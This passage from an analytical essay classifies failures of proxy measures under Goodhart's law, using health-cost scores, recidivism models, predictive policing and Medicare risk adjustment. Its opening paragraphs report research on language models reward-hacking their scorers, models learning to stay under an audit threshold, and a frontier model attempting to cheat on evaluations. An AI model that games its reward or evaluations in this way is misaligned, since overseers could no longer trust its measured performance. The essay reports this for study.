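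This is arguably extremal Goodhart by the 2018 definitions, though Wang and colleagues describe it in economic terms. Advice on where to look something up can indicate a careful answer, but not when a model gives it in almost every answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Training changes the answers, so one could also call it an intervention and the failure causal. The extremal label fits better because the relation between such advice and careful answers fails for the kind of answer the model has started to write.

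Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, in which the language model manipulates its scorer. The small models in the 2026 experiment didn't address the scorer in their answers either, and they showed only a faint, statistically uncertain sign of learning to stay just below the audit threshold. More capable models now do exploit their tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depends heavily on how one counts the model's attempts to cheat.

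A cost model has no comparable way to improve its own results. This part of the argument is sound, but it rules out only one way an extremal failure can happen.

### Thin and thick tails

Selection alone can lower a goal if very large discrepancies are common enough. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare very quickly. A value at least 4 standard deviations above average is about 700 times rarer than one at least 2 above. In a power law, which has a thick tail, doubling a large value makes it rarer by the same factor however large it already is.

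In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out what this means for selection when the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal.

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the discrepancy | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps rising |
| Evenly spread, with a ceiling | Exponential | It rises, then levels off |
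| Evenly spread, with a ceiling | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the population average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | It eventually falls |

The fall occurs because, among cases that clear the cut-off, those with a lower goal tend to clear it by more. Suppose the goal runs from 0 to 1 and the cut-off for the proxy is 4. A case with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 3 to clear the cut-off, and a case with a goal of 0 needs at least 4. Under a power law, cases that need a larger discrepancy also tend to exceed the minimum by more. With the exponent that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots, cases with a goal of 1 that clear the cut-off do so by 2 on average, and those with a goal of 0 by 2.7.

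The worst of the admitted cases therefore tend to have the highest proxy values, and raising the cut-off removes good cases faster than bad ones. Under an exponential distribution, both would clear the cut-off by the same average amount, so raising it would not affect the goal.

The selection pressure needed for a reversal varies widely. In one of their examples, the goal and the discrepancy both follow power laws, and the discrepancy's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's. The reversal starts at about one case in four million, or 15 nats. If the goal has a ceiling instead, a discrepancy of the same relative size can cause a reversal at around one case in 256, or 5.5 nats. In both examples the proxy is almost perfectly correlated with the goal across the whole population, so a regulator can't tell from a high correlation how strictly it can select.

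These models have no fixed breaking point, since M is always the goal plus a discrepancy. But a regulator who had seen only moderate values of M would wrongly expect the goal to keep rising with M. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, so the goal's reversal arguably counts as extremal under their definitions.

Need and discrepancy are unlikely to be unrelated in a hospital, and Majka and El-Mhamdi allow for that. They first consider a normally distributed goal with variance a and discrepancy with variance b, where the covariance between them is c. When the variance of the goal is the larger one, the average goal among cases above a very high cut-off m is approximately

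m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 when need and discrepancy are unrelated. It falls to 0.73 if their covariance c is 0.2 and rises to 0.94 if c is −0.2. The covariance would be negative if the sickest patients missed the most care. The goal keeps rising for all three values of c, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls towards zero, a pattern Majka and El-Mhamdi call "benign" Goodhart.

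The outcome is much worse in their other example, where the discrepancy follows a power law and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. Stricter selection therefore drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a thinner tail, the opposite of what one might expect from the earlier results. One constructed example can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a hospital needs to know which patients have the largest discrepancies, as well as how large they are.

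### The patients with the highest costs

Health costs are a good test because they have a thick tail. The discrepancy between cost and need may have a thicker tail than need itself, depending partly on how the hospital measures need. If it counts chronic conditions, need has a practical ceiling while a bill can run into the millions, so most of the variation among the very largest bills would be discrepancy. If need instead means the cost of the care a patient ought to receive, it may have a thick tail too, because some illnesses are that expensive to treat.

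Ranking patients by predicted cost reduces the danger, because a well-fitted model averages out unpredictable bills, such as those from a car accident. But the model can still predict an expensive treatment that continues every year.

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 patients, and 100 of them take an expensive drug that keeps their condition stable. Their need for a nurse is average, scored here as 0, but their predicted costs are the highest in the hospital. Among the other patients, need is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ranking them by predicted cost gives the same order as ranking them by need. These figures are invented.

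| Share admitted | Nats | Share of places that go to patients on the drug | Average need of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2% | 1.73 |
| Top 3% | 3.5 | 7% | 2.14 |
| Top 1% | 4.6 | 20% | 2.19 |
| Top 0.5% | 5.3 | 40% | 1.83 |
| Top 0.2% | 6.2 | 100% | 0 |

Average need among admitted patients peaks when the hospital admits about 1.5 per cent of patients, which corresponds to 4.2 nats of optimisation, and collapses as the hospital admits fewer. This can happen even if the cost model is perfectly accurate and nobody has generated anything or changed any record. The usual relation between cost and need fails in a region that an ordinary cut-off can reach, which is enough for extremal Goodhart.

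Real cost scores may not behave like this. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, patients at the 97th percentile, the programme's cut-off, were still much more ill than average, so the score had not failed at that point. But the top 1 per cent make up only a third of the patients above the cut-off, and their need could level off or fall without contradicting that result.

The pneumonia records come closest to a documented case in supervised learning of a relation that changes at the extreme, because doctors gave different care to the patients they thought most at risk. But the change depended on whether a patient had asthma, not on how extreme the score was, so the records are not a clear case of extremal Goodhart.

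MIRI's basketball example is clearly extremal and involves only choosing among existing people. It also requires extraordinary selection pressure, about 22 nats to pick one man out of four billion. A cost score could fail under much weaker selection or not at all. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm could check this with its national data. The top 1 per cent of patients would be about 37,000 people, enough to test whether the number of chronic conditions keeps rising with the score all the way to the top.

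## Whether fitting a biased label more closely can make decisions worse

When the goal fell in the reward-model experiments, it fell because optimisation kept getting stronger. A developer can cause a similar reversal even if a hospital or court keeps its cut-off moderate. Adding a single feature to an ordinary regression can make it predict the label better and the goal worse.

Many researchers favour a "kitchen-sink" approach, giving the model every available feature. They reason that a useful feature will improve the predictions and that the fitting algorithm will give a useless one almost no weight. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that, with a biased label, this reasoning holds for predicting the label but can fail for predicting the goal.

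### When an extra feature hurts

Suppose a model uses features x, such as a defendant's age and past arrests, and its developer is thinking of adding another feature, z. With plenty of data, the two possible scores are

S₁ = E[M | x], without z

S₂ = E[M | x, z], with z

The theorem compares their average squared errors:

E[(S₂ − G)²] − E[(S₁ − G)²] = (E[(S₁ − M)²] − E[(S₂ − M)²]) − 2E[Cov(S₂, G | x)]

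The left side is how much worse S₂ is than S₁ at predicting the goal. The bracket on the right is how much better S₂ is at predicting the label, and it can't be negative. The covariance in the last term measures whether, among people with the same x, those with a higher S₂ also tend to have a higher G. If the average covariance is zero or negative, S₂ loses at least as much accuracy on the goal as it gains on the label.

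A corollary gives a simpler test for a single feature that enters the score linearly. The developer should leave z out if, among people with the same x, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the goal, or the other way round:

sign(E[Cov(G, z | x)]) = −sign(E[Cov(M, z | x)])

Developers can work out the right side from their own records. The left side involves G, which they usually don't have.

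Adding a feature always makes predictions of the goal worse when its slopes for the label and the goal have opposite signs, but it can also do so when the signs agree. Suppose that, among people with the same x, each extra unit of z goes with 10 more units of the label and 4 more units of the goal. For each extra unit of z, a model without z predicts the goal 4 units too low, while a model with z predicts it 6 units too high. By the theorem, a linear feature makes predictions of the goal worse whenever its slope for the goal is less than half its slope for the label.

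None of this can happen if the label is the goal plus independent noise. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that in this case more information never hurts on average. Noise unrelated to both x and z only adds the same constant to everybody's score. A developer who assumes that label errors are random therefore has good reason to use every feature, though the assumption itself may be wrong.

### Why heavier policing can be a sign of less offending

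Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple model of crime. Z is how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood, B is the person's offending and A is their arrests. In each of two periods,

B = βZ + personal factors

A = αZ + γB + luck

The personal factors partly persist, with a covariance of δ between the two periods. All the variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A court wants to predict offending in the second period, but it has only arrest records and neighbourhoods.

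The important case is β = 0, where people offend equally in every neighbourhood. The neighbourhood alone doesn't help predict offending in this case, but it does once the court also knows a person's past arrests. Suppose two men have two past arrests each. If the police catch one offence in two where the first man lives, and one in five where the second man lives, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about ten. The man from the heavily policed neighbourhood is therefore less likely to offend again.

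In the model, among people with the same past arrests, the covariance between policing and later offending is −αγδ. This is negative as long as patrols and offending both lead to arrests and people who offended before tend to offend again. But the covariance between policing and later arrests is positive, because the patrols are still there. The signs are opposite, so the court should leave the neighbourhood out of its predictions.

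Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 in their simulation. The table gives the results that their equations imply for β = 0.

| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, later arrests | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Root mean squared error, later offending | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Correlation of score with later arrests | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of score with later offending | 0.16 | 0.03 |
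| Average later arrests, highest-scoring 3% | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Average later offending, highest-scoring 3% | 0.36 | 0.07 |

A court that gave everybody the same average score would have an error of 1 for offending, so the larger model is worse than no model. Its score has a correlation of 0.99 with neighbourhood policing, so it measures little besides how heavily each neighbourhood is policed. Yet it would appear much better than the smaller model in a test on new arrest records.

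The reversal can occur even when offending differs somewhat across neighbourhoods. With these settings, the signs are opposite only while β is below about 0.09, but the smaller model predicts offending with lower squared error until β reaches about 0.38. For an organisation that only ranks people, ranking accuracy matters more than squared error, and the larger model ranks better once β passes about 0.28.

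Some evidence suggests that patrols affect arrests in the way the model assumes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of drug dealing in Seattle, which found that concentrating police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for black dealers. Another study they cite used the movement of mobile phones to show that speeding tickets vary between neighbourhoods even for the same amount of speeding. The argument also applies in reverse to a city like Memphis, where few assaults lead to an arrest. A person with a short record there may have offended often, and adding the city to a model would lower the scores of people whose records already understate what they did.

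Leaving the neighbourhood out reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because past arrests also depend on where a person lives. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) found that errors were correlated with the neighbourhood whether or not the regression included it. A model that kept the neighbourhood and described how offending and patrols produce arrests did better, but its assumptions were centred on the true values of β and γ, which a real court wouldn't know.

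### Felony arrests with assumed offending

To test the idea on more realistic data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests of black and non-Hispanic white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The smaller one used a person's age and number of past arrests, much like many tools courts already use. The larger one also used whether the arrest took place in a police district with disproportionately many arrests.

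The records contain real rearrests but not real offending, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of committing another offence of

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ))

where Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 elsewhere. They chose the numbers for age and past arrests to resemble those in a regression on actual rearrests. But they had no data from which to estimate ρ, the relationship between the district and offending among people of the same age and record, so they tried a range of values from −2 to 2.

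The choice of ρ makes a large difference. By this formula, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43 per cent chance of offending again if the arrest took place outside a heavily policed district. If it took place inside one, the chance is 21 per cent when ρ is −1 and 67 per cent when ρ is 1.

The smaller model was better at telling future offenders from other people when ρ was negative, and the larger model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The simulation shows that the pattern can arise with a real mix of ages, records and districts, and with a yes-or-no outcome. It doesn't show that location makes recidivism scores worse in that county, because the result depends on an assumption about offending that nobody has checked. A reader who thinks that heavily policed districts really have more repeat offenders, even among people with the same record, could use the same simulation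 to argue for including location.

### Fewer features, more patients in need

In the second case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues didn't have to invent the goal, because their data include each patient's later health as well as later spending. Obermeyer's team released the data after its audit of the health cost score. The records are synthetic, and the team generated them to resemble the originals while protecting patients' privacy.

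Both new models predicted future costs. The larger one used 150 predictors, covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The smaller one used 128, all about current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then enrolled the patients with the highest scores and counted how many had at least three chronic conditions in the following year.

The smaller model identified more of these high-need patients and selected more black patients at every programme size tested, up to about 20,000 places. The larger model selected people with high predicted costs, who were disproportionately white.

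This is the best evidence that the reversal can occur in practice, but the researchers removed 22 predictors together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused it. One was race, which the commercial algorithm in the original audit didn't use, so the comparison could overstate the problem for similar tools. The count of chronic conditions also depends on diagnosis, as it did in the audit, so a model restricted to current health records may have an advantage in predicting future ones, including any gaps the two share.

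*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports the same pattern in a simulated example. Models with more information predicted the proxy label better, but a model restricted to interpretable features predicted the true label best. But the restricted features in this example already contained everything relevant to the true label, so the extra information could only have helped predict the proxy.

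### Features that reveal a person's group

The larger cost model had direct information about race, but a model can often infer a person's group from other features. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how this affects label bias. They used five datasets of ordinary records and two of medical images (X-rays and skin photographs). In the training data, they switched some of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as a high income or a good credit risk, to unfavourable ones. For the medical images, the favourable label was the presence of a condition, since it leads to medical attention. They left the test data unchanged.

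They measured the gap between the groups in the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a favourable label whom the model correctly identifies. They also trained a separate model to predict each person's group from the other features. For this second model, an AUC of 0.5 would mean that the features don't help predict the group, and an AUC of 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly.

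| Dataset and grouping | AUC for guessing the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% switched | Gap, all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| US incomes, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| US incomes, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
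| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap generally grew most in datasets whose features revealed the group most clearly. Because the datasets differ in many other ways, Ceccon and colleagues also removed features one at a time from the income-by-gender and employment data, starting with the feature most correlated with the group. As the group became harder to guess, switching labels affected the gap less, especially in the income data.

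A model can have a small gap between groups and still perform badly for both. When every favourable label for black defendants was switched to unfavourable, the COMPAS model's true positive rate fell from 68 to 7 per cent for black defendants and from 85 to 22 per cent for white defendants. The features didn't separate the groups well enough for the model to confine the error to black defendants, so much of it affected white defendants too. Removing features that reveal a person's group can therefore spread the error more evenly without reducing it.

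Ceccon and colleagues also found a version of the reversal that comes from adding people, rather than features, to the training data. With 20 per cent of the labels switched, leaving out the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap in six of the eight comparisons. This result is only suggestive, because in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs.

The researchers added the label errors themselves, so the experiments can't show how large such errors are in practice. The experiments also treat the original labels as correct, even though the COMPAS labels record arrests rather than crimes. A wider gap between groups also doesn't mean that the model is less accurate overall. The study helps explain which features are dangerous under label bias, but it doesn't test the theorem directly.

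### Which variant the reversal belongs to

Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss adding features to a model, so any classification of the reversal is again an inference. The reversal isn't causal Goodhart, because it appears before anyone acts on either score. It isn't adversarial either, because nobody in the case studies responds to the predictive model. The police in the simple model do affect the labels, but they patrol without using the score.

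It also isn't extremal Goodhart. In the health data, the smaller model did better both with small programmes and with programmes large enough to take about two fifths of all patients. In the arrest model, the relation between the label and the goal is the same everywhere.

The remaining variant is the regressional one. The arrest model with β = 0 closely matches Manheim and Garrabrant's case of an ignored additional cause. The ignored cause is policing, which is normally distributed, as their regressional version requires. Selecting people with high scores therefore also selects for heavy policing. Adding the neighbourhood to the model strengthens this effect, because the score can then track policing directly.

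The simplest regressional model doesn't predict this harm, because its noise is unrelated to the features. When the error is correlated with the features, a stricter cut-off may still help. In the arrest example, the people with the highest scores offend slightly more than average under either model, and raising the cut-off raises the average offending of the people selected. The harm comes from switching to a score that fits the label better.

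The reversal therefore doesn't fit the usual mathematical definitions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "strong" when the average value of the goal falls as the cut-off for the proxy rises. The arrest example isn't strong by that definition, even though the court's decisions become much worse when it adopts the more accurate model.

The failure need not be extremal, even if choosing the model with the best accuracy on the label counts as selection. One could treat the candidate models as the states, accuracy on arrests as the proxy and accuracy on offending as the goal. The failure would then be extremal if better accuracy on arrests usually brought better accuracy on offending, and this relation failed only for the most accurate models. But the relation can fail at the first step. If the developer starts with no features and adds only the neighbourhood, the error for arrests falls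 from 1 to 0.92 and the error for offending rises from 1 to 1.08.

### How common the reversal is

Diabetes allows a rare test on real data in which the goal is measured as well as the label. A US health survey asks people whether a doctor has diagnosed them with diabetes and also measures their blood sugar. Among people with diabetes, around 29 per cent of those without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses could therefore underestimate uninsured people's risk.

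In Mikhaeil and colleagues' results, adding insurance status to such a model made almost no overall difference to its predictions, although they report that it made them worse. Both versions classified 85.8 per cent of people correctly and had the same average squared error to three decimal places. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 57.4 to 57.3 per cent.

If 14 per cent of both insured and uninsured people have diabetes, a rough calculation suggests that about 11.8 per cent of the insured and 9.9 per cent of the uninsured have a diagnosis. A feature that shifts scores by less than two percentage points won't change overall accuracy much, but it could still cause some uninsured people to miss a blood test if their scores are close to the cut-off.

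A proof shows that the reversal can happen, and it did happen in a synthetic dataset, but in a real one it was close to zero. These results aren't enough to estimate how often it happens. Researchers would need many datasets that record both the label and the goal for the same people. They could then train models on the label with different sets of features, and count how often the features that improved predictions of the label worsened the selection of people.

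A single hospital could learn a lot from a much smaller study. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small to train a model may be large enough to show which features to leave out. In the arrest example with β = 0, measuring the true offending of about 130 randomly chosen people would usually be enough to show that the neighbourhood's slope for offending is less than half its slope for arrests. Showing that the two slopes have opposite signs would take about 1,600 people. A hospital could examine a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely see a doctor, and compare their health with the features in its cost model.

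Courts have no equivalent of the blood test. Surveys that ask people about their own offending could help, but people may not answer truthfully, and Mikhaeil and colleagues consider the true crime rate impossible to observe. The decision to include a defendant's neighbourhood in a recidivism score may still depend on what the developer believes about crime there.

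## Whether naming the variant shows which repair will work

Leaving a defendant's neighbourhood out of a risk score can reduce the harm from a biased label, but it wouldn't stop a police department from sending patrols to the places where it has recorded the most crime. If each repair works on one variant of Goodhart's law and fails on the others, naming the variant would help an organisation choose a repair in a way that calling the problem "measurement error" would not. Researchers usually test a repair only on the problem they designed it for, so readers mostly have to infer how it would work on another variant.

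### A different label

The most direct repair for a label that mismeasures need is to predict something else. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this with the hospital data from their audit. They trained three new models on two thirds of the data, without using race, and tested them on the rest. The models predicted one outcome each: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Avoidable costs seemed promising because care programmes mainly prevent medical crises and tend to increase other spending, such as on primary care and help at home.

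The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the black share of the group, and the group still accounts for almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital that wanted to prevent crises would therefore lose very little by switching.

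Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated filling the programme's places, which were enough for 1.3 per cent of patients. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted costs would have covered 4.7 per cent of all active chronic conditions, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have covered 7.6 per cent. The patients the hospital enrolled had 3.3 per cent of these conditions.

The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same data, predictors and training method. With the new label, black patients had 7,758 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, down 84 per cent from 48,772. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021) reports that Obermeyer later said his team had found similar results with other partners,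 inside and outside health care, but gives no figures.

Because only the label changed, this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. It is weaker evidence about patients' health, because the index was partly designed to predict health and the researchers measured the remaining bias by counting chronic conditions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Both the index and the count would miss undiagnosed illnesses.

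A better label can also be more exposed to the other variants. If a nurse keeps a patient out of the emergency department, the patient's avoidable costs fall, and a model retrained on those costs will give similar patients a lower priority. Avoidable cost is a good label because it is close to what the programme tries to change, but for the same reason the programme distorts it more than it distorts total cost. Fixing the regressional problem could therefore make the causal one worse, although the effect would be tiny in a hospital that enrols 1.3 per cent of its patients.

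The count of chronic conditions has a different weakness, because it comes from diagnosis records, which can be inflated. Nobody seems to have inflated diagnoses to get patients into the care programme. But if a health system's income came to depend on the count, it would have the same reason to add diagnoses as a private Medicare plan has.

### A model of how the label goes wrong

An organisation without a better label can keep the biased one and model its errors. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this with Bayesian models, which combine data with prior assumptions about unobserved quantities. In their diabetes model, each person has a hidden severity. People above one threshold have diabetes, but doctors diagnose only those above a second, higher threshold, which is raised further for people without insurance.

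The researchers couldn't find these thresholds from diagnosis records, so they worked them out from published estimates of how many people have diabetes and how many of them are undiagnosed. The correction roughly multiplies the odds of a diagnosis by 1.23 for insured people and 1.46 for uninsured people to get the odds of diabetes. A 20 per cent chance of a diagnosis becomes a 24 per cent chance of diabetes for someone with insurance and 27 per cent for someone without it.

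The corrected model classified 86.2 per cent of people correctly, compared with 85.8 per cent for ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses and 86.1 per cent for a regression trained on people's true disease status. The overall gain is small because the ordinary regressions were already almost as accurate as the one trained on true disease status. The correction matters more for uninsured people, whose risk the ordinary regressions had understated most.

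This approach depends on knowing how the errors arise, and a court has no equivalent of the published diabetes estimates. In the simple model of crime from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, heavier policing goes with more arrests both directly, with strength α, and through any extra offending in heavily policed areas, with strength βγ. Arrest data show only the total, α + βγ. If γ is 0.4, a total of 0.4 could mean that all of it comes directly from policing (α = 0.4, β = 0) or that half comes from more offending (α = 0.2, β = 0.5).

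When Mikhaeil and colleagues gave their model roughly correct values for β and γ, its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood policing. When they gave it a wrong value for β, the systematic errors returned. They recommend that analysts who don't know β and γ try a range of values and see how much the predictions change.

The correction would also go out of date in a feedback loop. If a department adjusted its arrest records for last year's patrols and then moved the patrols, it would need a new adjustment for this year's records.

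Guerdan and colleagues come closest to directly testing one repair on another problem. In their simulation, a model that ignored the effect of treatment did worse than the full method even when it was trained on people's true outcomes, so perfect labels were not enough once decisions affected the outcome. They warn that correcting one problem alone can create false confidence in a model.

### Features from a rubric

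In hiring and admissions, the label is often a past judgement of an applicant, and there may be no better label to use. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* describes a repair that changes the features rather than the labels, tested on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. The team treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the true labels. It then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b up to 2.5.

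A common way to use essays and letters in a model is to have a language model turn them into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. The team left gender out of the features, but a model could still infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. The researchers also made male and female versions of each application that differed only in signs of gender, such as names and pronouns. The predicted advantage of the male version was

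2b × 0.912 − 0.67

Changing those signs shifted the apparent probability that the applicant was a man by 0.912. With b = 1, the male version scored about 1.2 points higher. With b = 2.5, it scored 3.9 points higher, and a programme that admitted the top fifth of applicants would have taken almost no women.

The repair replaces the embeddings with 396 features that admissions staff consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of recommendations. A language model scores each application on every feature. With these features, the advantage of the male version almost disappeared. At every level of bias, the selected class was also more balanced by gender and had higher true scores than the classes the other methods chose.

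Deleting signs of gender from the documents was less effective, since a model could still predict gender from the edited text with an AUC of 0.81. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions also did worse. With unbiased labels, the embedding model had slightly favoured women, probably because it missed relevant qualifications that were more common among them, so averaging lowered scores that women deserved.

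The test favoured the rubric because the artificial bias depended only on gender, which the rubric leaves out. The officers' scores, which were treated as the truth, also rest on much the same criteria as the rubric. The paper acknowledges that a biased label can still distort the weight on a legitimate feature. If women do more public service, for example, a label biased against women will make public service look less valuable than it is. A court would face a harder problem, because any plausible rubric for predicting reoffending would include past arrests, which reflect where the police patrolled.

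Rubrics may also be open to manipulation. The admissions rubric counts references to relevant technical skills in recommendation letters, so an applicant who knew this could ask her referees to mention those skills.

### Discounting what the patrols found

A police department in a feedback loop finds more crime in a district partly because it sends more officers there. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records from a district in proportion to its share of patrols. In their urn model, the department draws a second ball after an officer finds a crime, and adds a ball for the crime only if the two balls are different colours.

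If A gets a share p of the patrols, and the chances of finding a crime on a visit are λ_A and λ_B, the expected number of records kept per day is

District A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

District B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

Both expressions contain p(1 − p), so the patrols cancel out and the records accumulate in the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B. Here is what happens over 1,000 days if A gets 90 per cent of patrols, and officers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B:

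| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept | 9 | 9.9 |

Without the correction, A appears to have eight times as much crime as B. The remaining records give the right ratio, but the department has thrown away about four fifths of its data. It could instead keep every record and give more weight to crimes from lightly patrolled districts, a method survey statisticians have had since 1952. Each crime in B would then count nine times as much as one in A, so a few chance discoveries in B could change the estimate a lot.

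In simulations with the Oakland data, the corrected urn settled close to the right division of patrols. When the records that went into PredPol were filtered in the same way, its predictions still fluctuated, but around the right division. A department could filter its records without access to the software's internal workings, and it wouldn't need to filter crimes that residents report.

The correction removes only the effect of the number of patrols. Suppose people offend equally in both districts, but officers in A stop twice as many people per patrol and so find twice as many offences. The corrected urn would eventually send two thirds of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when crime records don't reflect the true rates. The correction also couldn't restore robberies that a commander had recorded as lost property.

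### Decisions made at random

Discounting can't help if a district gets no patrols, because there are no records to adjust. Ensign and colleagues point out that an officer sent to a random district each day would learn the true rates without any correction. A department could instead assign only one in ten patrols at random and compare districts using only the records from those patrols.

Small differences between districts would take a long time to detect. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the department would need about 15,000 random visits to each district to distinguish a 10 per cent chance of finding crime from an 11 per cent chance. It would need only about 200 to distinguish 10 per cent from 20 per cent, and the larger difference matters much more for deciding where to patrol.

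A bank could similarly lend to a small random share of the applicants its model rejects, and accept the losses from extra defaults as the cost of the data. Hospitals often can't do this. In the invented pneumonia example, patients with asthma had a 20 per cent chance of dying at home and a 5 per cent chance in intensive care, so sending a random 100 of them home would cause about 15 more deaths.

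Random decisions don't repair a biased label. A randomly assigned officer still records only the offences he notices, and a randomly chosen patient who can't get to a clinic still has low bills. Repairing the label requires measuring the goal directly for the people in the sample, as the US health survey does by testing blood sugar. A random sample measured this way would help with label bias, feedback and falsified outcome records, so an organisation that could afford one wouldn't need to know which variant it had.

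### Deductions and audits in Medicare Advantage

Medicare has tried two repairs for the extra diagnoses that private insurers record. One is a flat deduction, currently 5.9 per cent, from every private plan's risk scores. If a plan has inflated its scores by 6 per cent, the deduction makes its payments about right. A plan that has inflated them by 16 per cent still gets about 9 per cent too much, and one that hasn't inflated them gets about 6 per cent too little. Differences of this size are realistic, since Geruso and Layton's estimates range from 6 to 16 per cent.

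The deduction recovers money without removing the incentive to add diagnoses. It is the same for every plan, so an insurer that stopped adding diagnoses would lose income and still face the deduction. This is the wasteful equilibrium that Hennessy and Goodhart describe.

Audits are more selective because they check whether a patient's medical records support the diagnoses an insurer reported. They have recovered little so far. When the agency that runs Medicare announced expanded audits in May 2025, it said its last significant recovery had followed an audit of payments for 2007. The Kaiser settlement came from legal claims, not from these audits, and is less than 1 per cent of the overpayment MedPAC estimates for 2026 alone.

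This kind of audit would not help with the bias in the care programme's cost label. An auditor could check every bill and find no mistakes, because the missing costs are for care that patients never received.

### Scores designed to withstand manipulation

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, try to prevent the problem instead of recovering money afterwards. They estimate how hard it is for people to change different kinds of behaviour, then look for a decision rule that still works after people respond to it, even if everyone knows the rule.

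Hennessy and Goodhart's formula for the inflation of a score is β²/c, where β is a feature's weight and c measures how hard the feature is to change. At the same weight, a feature that is ten times easier to change inflates the score ten times as much. A regulator who expects manipulation can therefore do better by putting less weight on features that are easy to change.

The team tested its method in a field experiment in Kenya. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economists' randomised trials, participants completed a survey in Nairobi and installed a phone app. Each week, the app invited them to a "challenge" that used either an ordinary decision rule or a manipulation-resistant one. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the resistant rules outperformed those from standard supervised learning.

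This is better evidence than a simulation, such as the test on Brazilian spam, because real people could respond to the rules. But researchers set these challenges for volunteers, and people applying for a loan or a welfare benefit might try harder to manipulate a score. The team has since given the work a more modest title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

A rule that resists manipulation can still predict the wrong thing. It might also make label bias worse, though the experiment didn't test this. People can't easily change their age or move to another neighbourhood, so a rule designed to resist manipulation would tend to rely on such features. These features also often reveal a person's group, and in the arrest example a court did better by leaving the neighbourhood out.

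### Whether a causal diagram would do as well

A sceptic could accept that different problems need different repairs and still see no use for Goodhart's law, because an analyst could choose a repair using a causal diagram, which has an arrow for each direct influence. An arrow from healthcare access to spending represents the biased cost label. An arrow from patrols to crime records represents feedback, and one from a published score to the diagnoses that insurers report represents manipulation. The analyst would ask which arrow each repair removes or corrects for.

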